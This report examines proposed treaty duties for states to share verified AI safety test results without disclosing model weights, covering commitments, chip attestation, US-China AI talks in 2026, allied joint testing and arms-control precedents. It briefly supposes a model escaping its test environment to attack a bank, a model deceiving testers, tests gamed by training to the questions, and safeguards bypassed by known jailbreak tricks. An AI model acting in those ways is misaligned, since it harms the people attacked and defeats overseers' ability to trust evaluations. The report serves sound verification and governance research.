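# Treaty Duties to Share Verified AI Safety Claims and Test Results Without Disclosing the Models

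## What would governments be asked to share, and why is it hard?

A treaty duty to share verified AI safety claims would require each member state to tell the others what its largest AI training runs did and how the resulting models scored on safety tests. The other states could check these reports, but the models, the data and code behind them, and the test questions would stay secret. No known treaty in force contains such a duty. So far there are only proposals, most written since 2023, and computer security tools that companies already use for other purposes.

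The case for the duty to share resembles the case for verification in arms control. A state that holds back a dangerous model gains little if its rival releases a similar one, and may fall behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that states may therefore refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can confirm that others are limiting theirs.

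### The model, the training run and the test

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A computation called a training run sets the weights by feeding the model huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model.

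Engineers measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Suppose that state A reports having trained a model, M, on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak rate of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and on average A used 40% of that capacity. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run took

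100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

The size is realistic because, according to Baker and colleagues, the most advanced AI development was already approaching the use of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

State A also reports that M scored below an agreed limit on a biological-weapons test. Such a test is an evaluation, which measures what a model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. This one might consist of several hundred questions about the steps that a weapon-builder would find hardest. State B must decide whether to believe State A's claims.

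Both of A's statements are safety claims, meaning specific, checkable statements about a model, its training or its use. A safety claim that A formally reports to other states is a declaration, whether or not anyone has checked it. It becomes a verified claim only if it comes with evidence that B can check without relying on A's word. The technical literature calls A, the declaring state, the Prover and B, the checking state, the Verifier.

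### Secrets on both sides

B cannot settle the matter from outside. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but the same chips can run almost any computation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observed that training a beneficial model and training one for criminal misuse require identical hardware and differ at most in code and data. Even an inspector who walked through A's data centre during those 90 days would have learned little about what the machines were computing.

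If A sells access to M, B could pose as a customer and run its own tests, but Baker and colleagues point out three limits. The tests would miss every model that A keeps for internal or military use. A dishonest operator might recognise the test questions and doctor the answers. The answers also would not show how A trained the model.

So B needs evidence from the inside, where A keeps what it most wants to protect. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the result of the entire training run, and the theft may leave no trace. The training code and data are nearly as sensitive, since a rival could use them to improve its own models. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because a state that opens up enough to show compliance also exposes itself. How far the tradeoff extends is open to dispute. Baker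 and colleagues consider the location of data centres only mildly sensitive and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues expect more resistance, at least from armed forces that see AI chips as crucial to their strength.

B also has to keep its test questions secret, for two reasons given in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026). Writing a good test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons takes some of that knowledge, so the questions themselves can be dangerous. And if A knew the questions in advance, it could train M to pass the test without removing the underlying ability.

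Hiding the questions then creates a new worry for A, which has to run a test on its most valuable file without having read the test. Baker and colleagues suggest that A could insist on a program that runs the model but cannot read out its weights, and that reports only "pass" or "fail". B could also show A more of the test, but every question it reveals makes cheating easier, so no amount of disclosure fully satisfies both sides.

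### Four levels of disclosure

What A gives away depends on which of four things B receives.

| Level | What B receives about M | What B can do with it | What A risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | The statement that M scored below the limit | Believe it or not | Very little |
| Verified claim | The same statement, with proof that the agreed test gave this result on the declared model | Confirm the result | The result, plus anything the checking process leaks |
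| Evidence | Test answers, training records, lists of data | Judge how well A ran the test and the training | Clues to A's methods; dangerous answers in B's hands |
| Model | Weights and code | Run any test, but also use, alter and copy M | Everything, with no way to take it back |

The duty is to share the verified claim, but proving the claim usually requires something to examine the evidence and the model, even if no official from state B ever does. Most proposals therefore give that job to a program running in a secure enclave (a protected part of a processor that hides data from the machine's owner) or a neutral data centre (a small, heavily guarded site that both states oversee). For this reason, Baker and colleagues use "declaration" more broadly, to cover the weights, data and code that state A feeds into the protected machinery.

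The amount of information that leaves the sealed place roughly measures the danger. A yes-or-no verdict is one bit, while a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is two terabytes. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or a small piece of the training data.

### Fingerprints and signatures

Two tools recur in nearly every proposal. One is the hash commitment, a short fingerprint of a file that can later show whether the file has changed, without revealing its contents. On the day training ends, A runs the file of M's weights through a public procedure that turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and gives the string to B. Months later, A brings a file to the neutral data centre for testing, and a computer there repeats the procedure. The two strings will match only if A has brought the original file, so the check detects a switch to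 a less dangerous model or a change to even a single weight. B cannot recover the weights from the string.

A fingerprint alone does not hide content that is easy to guess. If A committed to a test score between 0 and 100, B could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. To prevent this, A would attach a long random number to the score before computing the fingerprint, and keep that number secret until it opened the commitment.

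Commitments also let B check a large set of records while seeing only a small part of it. A can commit to millions of records of what its chips did, and B then picks some at random to check. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random picks will hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 picks would have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are.

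But while a hash authenticates a file, it reveals nothing about the process that produced it, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes. B would know that the tested model is the one A committed to, but not whether that model came out of the 90-day run. A hash also wouldn't help B notice that A is secretly using a near-copy of M, because even a tiny change to the weights produces a completely different hash.

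The other tool is attestation, a signed statement by a chip about which code and data it ran. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the biological-weapons test finishes, the chip uses that key to sign a short message stating that the program with this fingerprint ran on the weights with that fingerprint, and that the output was "below the limit". B checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but not create them. B learns the result and which program and weights file produced it, without seeing the weights.

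*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), drawing on a RAND report, lists security features already built into the H100, a chip now on the market: keys fused in at manufacture, a start-up check on the chip's basic software, and remote attestation. Remote attestation is reliable only if the keys stay secret, since anyone who extracts one can sign false statements. Industry designed these features for commercial customers, and Harack doubts that current versions would withstand a determined attack by a state such as the United States or China. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true, would remove the need to trust the chip but would require far more computation.

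### What state B has to establish

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, separates the question of whether a state's declaration is correct from the question of whether it is complete. Baker and colleagues started from that division and arrived at four things for a checking state to establish. In the case of A and M they are:

- A produced M as it claims. A might have invented parts of the training history, or put forward a weaker model in place of the one that the 90-day run produced.
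- M has the claimed properties. A declaration can be honest about how A made M and still describe a model that breaks the limit, so B needs the test result itself.
- A's known data centres have no large undeclared use. Suppose that the 100,000 chips really worked at 60% of capacity and not at 40%. Over 90 days the difference is about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for an undeclared run half the size of the declared one.
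- A has no hidden data centres. If it has, B could check every statement about the known sites, find them all true, and still miss the model that matters.

If all four hold, A cannot have broken the rules through any large-scale use of AI chips, which Baker and colleagues take to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. A cheating state needs only one gap and will choose the one where detection is least likely, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. However, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state could instead combine small violations in several places, none of them large enough to stand out. They propose setting the reporting thresholds lower to leave a margin.

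How many of the four checks B needs depends on the wording of the claim. To verify "M scored below the limit", B needs only the two checks on M itself. To verify "None of our models scored above the limit", B needs all four, because the claim also covers models B has never heard of. Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one takes a large amount of evidence of different kinds. It helps B that chips are physical objects in finite supply, so the more of their capacity A can account for, the less is left for anything hidden. A treaty that let each state choose which models to report would be much easier to verify but much less useful, since states would leave out the models of most concern.

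### How the idea developed

The vocabulary of verifiable claims comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* is mainly about AI developers, whose ethical principles outsiders could not check, and covers arms control in an appendix. Brundage and colleagues defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and argument. They deliberately set a looser standard than mathematical proof, and acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all. One question motivating the report was how a developer can know that its competitors are not cutting corners, and this question applies almost unchanged to states.

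Shavit proposed a way for governments to check the training runs that developers declare. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run and supply fingerprints of it, and inspectors would sample chips to see whether the snapshots matched a declared run. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Shavit assumed an opponent who cheats whenever he can still appear compliant, and listed reporting requirements for large training runs among the rules the design could support. Shavit presented the design as a set of open problems, and the snapshot hardware was still unavailable when Harack and colleagues reviewed it in 2025.

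Two surveys followed in 2024. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compared ten ways of detecting unauthorised training runs and data centres, but did not cover test results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treated the authenticity of evaluations as a goal in its own right. They saw three difficulties: ensuring that the tester has the correct model, keeping the process secure for both parties, and having effective tests. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though they thought physical inspections could often replace missing technology.

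The two fullest treatments date from 2025, and their forecasts have not yet been tested in practice. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, and caution that the technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research advances substantially. Harack and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They judge that rules on data-centre computation would be unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort.

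Work since then has focused on single components. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would take fingerprints of all the information entering and leaving a data centre. It is still a design, and they estimate that developing a demonstration version would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) report experiments with a method that certifies a training run using quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour and occasional replays of part of the training. They built it for scientists who want to trust one another's results, and tested it on language models at scales from 100 million to 2 billion, far smaller than a run like the one state A declares.

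## What do governments tell each other about AI models today?

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks directly. By the start of December 2026, they had agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had publicly promised to tell the other how its models score on safety tests. Some allied governments have tested models together, but they do so voluntarily and depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

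### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and China began discussing AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. According to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, the two delegations planned a protocol on best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages the AI relationship with China, expected the protocol to use American practices, which the US would then spread to the rest of the world.

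In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first dialogue on AI within the regular US-China trade talks. China's commerce ministry confirmed this at a briefing covered by the National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quoted Bessent as wanting more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers.

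Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea in Washington a few days later. A White House fact sheet listed a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry announced the same two arrangements. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the ministry did not adopt the new name but said it respected the American wording.

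Both arrangements are voluntary. The governments announced them in a fact sheet and a ministry statement, which create no legal duties. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what the two sides would tell each other.

Some people on the Chinese side want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the channel could not remain a verbal understanding. After speaking to people involved in the negotiations, it set out three possible topics for the November dialogue. The first was a common scale of risks, including a definition of a serious loss of control over a model. The second was which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen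 if a state failed to report. The third was how to give other countries a say. This was a commentator's list and not an agreed agenda.

Trump's position in September left little room for sharing information about American models. He believed the United States was at least a year ahead and told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent has also accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models through distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. If he is right, a rival can learn a good deal from a model's answers alone, so Washington has a reason to be careful even with test transcripts.

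### Methods, incidents and results

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

Governments can exchange test methods without exchanging test results. A method covers such things as how many attempts a model gets at each question, which tools it may use and who grades the answers. If state A explained its biological-weapons test to state B at this level, B could build a similar test for its own models, but it would not know what M scored, or even whether A had tested M. Shared methods would still be useful groundwork, because "M scored below the limit on test T" is clear only if both states understand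 T in the same way. The two sides could discuss much of the method without revealing the questions.

Suppose that M breaks out of its test environment and attacks a bank in state B. From an incident notice sent through the channel, B would learn what had happened and perhaps how to respond. But the notice would come after the attack, and B would learn nothing from it about models that had not yet caused an incident. The notice would also be at best a declaration, since neither government has publicly said that the channel carries evidence B could check.

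### The November meetings

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own account. The state news agency Xinhua added that Xi had called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

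On his return, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". This was a change of tone, since he had argued that regulation would help China. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Asked in an NBC interview what minimal safeguards would involve, he answered that the leaders had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which cites Reuters.

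Bessent also told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks mention this understanding, so outsiders know of it mainly from the interview. It too is a voluntary commitment, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

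The dialogue itself was due to meet separately. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, apparently of November, and were still settling the agenda and participants. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still listed the session as due that month. It suggested that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the session took place and, if so, what it produced.

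Relations between the US and China were tense at the time. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry attacked US rules limiting remote access to computing power abroad and US sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged trade-secret theft. It said these measures went against what the two presidents had agreed, according to World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*.

### Joint testing among allies

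Friendly governments have more practice testing models together. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links the public bodies that study and test advanced AI. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Membership is voluntary and does not require governments to share results.

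The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the network's first joint exercise, a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It measured the model's general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and its tendency to make up facts that were not in a text it had been given.

Singapore led a second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two models in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get the models to break their safety rules. The strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the grading also varied, because the model that marked the answers sometimes disagreed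 with human reviewers. Two states could therefore run the same test on the same model and honestly report different scores.

The third exercise dealt with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by using software. One group of institutes studied fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another studied cyberattacks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* states that the participants were mainly interested in methodological problems, not in the results or the models' capabilities.

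These exercises also did not involve the hardest part of the treaty problem, which is proving claims about an undisclosed model. The first two used models with open weights, which anyone can download, so each institute could run its own copy.

The American and British institutes have also worked with unreleased models. Their governments signed a memorandum in April 2024 agreeing to develop tests together, exchange staff and share information. Later that year the institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two published joint reports.

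*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) reports that o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges in the American tests, while the best comparison model solved 35%. In the Claude tests, the American institute found that publicly known tricks could get around the built-in safeguards in most cases. These reports are probably the closest published precedent for governments sharing results on advanced models. But the sharing worked because both institutes had access to the models, which a rival government would not get, and could compare what they had seen for themselves.

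The arrangement also depended on the companies giving access voluntarily. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether allied governments now give each other unpublished results on the frontier models of 2026, because both governments and developers have reasons to keep such exchanges confidential.

A government can sometimes test a model without the developer's consent. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the American institute is now called, published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because DeepSeek releases its weights, CAISI could run the models on its own computers. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Governments cannot test a model this way if its weights are secret,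 and the treaty duty matters most for those models.

### What developers must tell their own governments

Companies train most of the leading AI models, and a government can share only the information it has. What the United States, China or the European Union could declare to others therefore depends on what each requires developers to report.

| Where | Which developers | What the authorities receive | Status |
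|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act | Those offering a model in the EU that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; training and test records on request; reports of serious incidents | Binding |
| EU: code of practice | Those that sign it | A safety framework and a report on each model; incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary to sign |
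| US: federal government | None, as a general rule | What companies agree to provide | Voluntary |
| US: California | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; for the largest companies, summaries of the risks from internal use | Binding |
| China | Those offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | A filing on the algorithm and a security assessment | Binding |

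Model M, with its 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations, would be far above both the European and the Californian thresholds.

The European Union comes closest to collecting the information a treaty would require. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can request records including the amount of computation used in training and the results of evaluations. Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice, and those that have not signed it must show compliance in another way. The Act also allows, but does not require, the European Commission to exchange confidential information, which could include test results, with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that protects it. The Act exempts military systems and, for the most part, models that are not yet on the market.

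The United States once had a similar federal rule. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that federal agencies had been examining AI models for more than five months. But no general law requires developers to submit their models or test results.

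The White House accord of September 2026 did not change this. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It is voluntary and has no legal force.

State law fills part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency services office, which may pass the reports on to the federal government. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The Californian law also requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Foreign governments, including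 China's, can read these summaries, but they contain only the company's unverified claims, and the company may redact trade secrets.

China's authorities also receive test results, but mostly about whether a chatbot produces forbidden content. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers certain generative AI services to the public. TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, describes how to test the answers. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. The document lists 31 risks, such as content that undermines state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy. The tests do not measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company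 develops but does not offer to the public in China.

### Do Washington and Beijing have anything to report?

Lee and Hedlin argue that neither the US nor the Chinese government now receives the information that an incident channel would need. Domestic rules largely support their claim. If an American company's model broke out of a test environment, the company might have 15 days to inform California, unless lives were in imminent danger. The report would then have to reach the federal government before anyone could use the channel. The company might well call the White House immediately, but the Chinese government could not rely on that.

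The argument needs some qualification for China, where since November 2025 network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. This rule would probably cover an AI agent that attacked outside computers. It probably would not cover a model that deceived its testers or that proved good at designing pathogens in an internal test, because no network would have been harmed.

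The gap is even wider for safety claims. People outside a company may notice the damage from an incident, but the company can keep a test result private indefinitely. To declare that all of its companies' models were within an agreed limit, either government would first have to require those companies to test every model and hand over the scores. A treaty duty would therefore require both countries to pass new domestic laws first.

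One proposed remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed his company to accepting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), from the news agency ANI. On-site evaluators could examine models that a company uses only internally and see warning signs well before a release.

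This could help other states only if the evaluators report their findings to the US government, not just to the company. Washington would then have something to declare, but the pledges are voluntary and come from American companies, so Beijing would learn nothing new about Chinese models. Beijing would also have little reason to trust evaluators admitted by American companies. It would want either its own evaluators on site, which neither side is likely to accept soon, or evidence it could check from outside.

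## What have other treaties made states disclose?

For decades, governments have reported closely guarded facts to their rivals under international agreements, mostly about weapons. None of these agreements covers AI models, but several had to solve the similar problem of letting a state prove something about an object or a factory without revealing how it worked. Five of these agreements differ widely in what members report and in who, if anyone, checks it.

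| Regime | What states report | How often | Who receives it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (2011–2026) | Numbers, types and locations of long-range nuclear weapons | Every six months, plus notices of changes | The other party | The other party's inspectors and satellites |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (since 1997) | Chemical weapons; plants that handle listed chemicals | On joining, then yearly | An international organisation and, through it, other members | The organisation's inspectors |
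| Nuclear safeguards (present form since the early 1970s) | Nuclear material and the design of the plants that hold it | Within 30 days of the end of any month in which stocks change; a full balance after each stocktaking | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | IAEA inspectors |
| Biological Weapons Convention returns (since 1987) | High-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks | Yearly | All members, through a UN office | Nobody |
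| OECD mutual acceptance of data (since 1981) | Which test laboratories they have inspected, and the outcome | Yearly | Other participating governments | National inspectors, whose work other participants review |

### New START

New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, U.S. Department of State, 2010) limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 long-range missiles and bombers. It also required the two countries to share a database of these weapons and report every change to it. Each missile and bomber carried a permanent serial number, so either side could follow individual weapons from base to repair shop and back. By early 2023 the two governments had exchanged more than 25,000 notices.

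Each government told its rival more than it told the public. Either government could publish the overall totals, but it needed the other's agreement to release coordinates, serial numbers or site diagrams. The treaty also banned hiding weapons from the other side's satellites, though it allowed normal practices such as using shelters at missile bases.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American think tank, ten were at bases with deployed weapons and eight were for weapons not in service. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the procedure. Inspectors named the base only after they had landed in the country, and the host then had an hour to stop moving missiles out of it. They chose a missile, and the host prepared its nose section out of their sight, putting a cover over each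 warhead. Each inspector could then look for up to 15 minutes from within five metres. The inspectors needed to know only how many warheads there were, and they could count them without seeing their shape under the covers.

Sometimes the host declared that an object on the missile was not a warhead at all. To check this, the two sides measured the natural background level of neutrons, *B*, away from the missile, and calculated a limit:

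limit = *B* + 4√*B*.

With a background of 100 counts, the limit is 140. Random variation in a count of 100 is about 10, so a non-nuclear object would very rarely exceed the limit. The inspectors then measured the object and recorded it as non-nuclear if the average count was no higher than the limit. The procedure required little trust in the equipment, because the side that had not supplied the detector could examine it beforehand.

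The inspections worked for nine years, despite disputes. *The New START Treaty* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, repeats Moscow's complaint that the United States had left 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers out of its totals by classifying them as converted to other uses. Both governments knew that the launchers and bombers existed but disagreed about whether they still counted toward the totals.

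The pandemic halted New START inspections in March 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after invading Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation altogether, although the treaty allowed only withdrawal, with three months' notice. The United States then stopped sending most of its own data.

Both countries said they would still respect the limits. WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, an ABC News story, reports that they did and that Washington never accused Moscow of breaking them. But the State Department's report to Congress for 2024 concluded that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of that year. American satellites could still see missile silos, but inspectors could not count the warheads inside.

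New START expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had already used the single five-year extension it allowed, and Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to its limits voluntarily, calling the treaty "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated", according to the Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). He wanted a new agreement that included China, but China's foreign ministry refused, saying its nuclear forces were not comparable with America's.

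Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow and Washington were not discussing the subject. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in the Sputnik article *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. Agreeing on that need does not restore New START's reports or inspections.

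### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent for the United States and China, because both belong to it and both let international inspectors into privately owned factories. Its 193 members must declare any chemical weapons within 30 days of joining, and report every year on plants that handle certain chemicals with peaceful uses. The reporting threshold is lower for more dangerous chemicals. A plant becomes reportable at one tonne a year for most chemicals on the convention's second list, which have limited commercial uses, and at 30 tonnes for those on the third list, which industry uses in bulk. Governments depend on companies for these figures, so each member must pass laws requiring its companies to supply them.

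The reports go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The treaty's confidentiality annex lets members mark what they send as confidential, and staff may see it only if their work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. If a member accuses the organisation of a leak, a special commission can hear the case.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host protect unrelated secrets during an inspection through what it calls managed access. When another member has demanded the inspection, the host can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

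The host can even restrict what a chemical analysis reveals. Inspectors can run their instrument in a mode that compares a sample with a library of banned and controlled chemicals and displays only the matches. They learn whether a nerve agent is present without learning the recipe of the company's new pesticide. State B would want a similar test of model M, one that gives a specific answer but displays much less information than the machine processes.

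Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have complied well with its rules on declared weapons. By July 2023 they had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared, with OPCW inspectors watching. The worst known violations involved chemicals that states had left out of their declarations. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that the programme might have involved more than 100 sites beyond the 26 or so that Syria had declared.

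The convention does let any member demand an inspection in such cases, at short notice and anywhere on another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No state has ever demanded one. A government that accused another in this way would harm its diplomatic relations, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA's system is closer to bookkeeping. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons must report all their nuclear material to the agency, which compares the books with what its inspectors measure. For each plant and period it calculates the material unaccounted for:

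unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If the stocktaking finds 517 kg, 3 kg are missing. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb, so a 3 kg shortfall would not by itself be alarming. But a 1% measurement error on a stock this size is about 5 kg. At very large plants, ordinary errors can hide the loss of enough material for a bomb, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and surprise visits. Proposals to account for the use of AI chips face the same measurement problem.

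The standard safeguards agreement obliges the IAEA to protect commercial secrets and to ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must study the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there. Plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges needed a special compromise, because the machines are trade secrets and can also make uranium for a bomb. In the early 1980s, a group of countries with this technology agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request. The inspectors follow an agreed route and do not need to see inside a centrifuge, because they are looking for changes in the pipework that might mean the plant is making weapons-grade uranium.

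The system has caught a false declaration by analysing physical traces. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples pointed to several operations over several years, so North Korea probably had plutonium it had not declared. The agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The IAEA's board then found North Korea in breach of its agreement with the agency. Baker and colleagues draw on this tradition in suggesting that an AI treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself and as a sign that the state is hiding something worse.

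Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme throughout the 1980s, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors missed it because they checked only the material Iraq had declared. After the programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that gives the agency more information and wider access. The protocol is voluntary, but most states have adopted it.

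The countries most important to an AI treaty have never accepted full IAEA safeguards. The United States, China and the other three recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian plants to open to the agency, so their experience is mainly of having other states inspected.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion. Each is supposed to fill in forms by 15 April on subjects including laboratories that work with the most dangerous organisms, biodefence research and past weapons programmes. A small UN office in Geneva collects the forms and passes them on. States protect their secrets by deciding what to write, and they can also keep their forms from the public.

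For more than three decades, fewer than half of the members sent a return in a typical year. The share passed half only in the early 2020s. When a government sends no return, the reason is probably more often that a small ministry lacks the staff or sees no point in sending one, though some governments might have something to hide.

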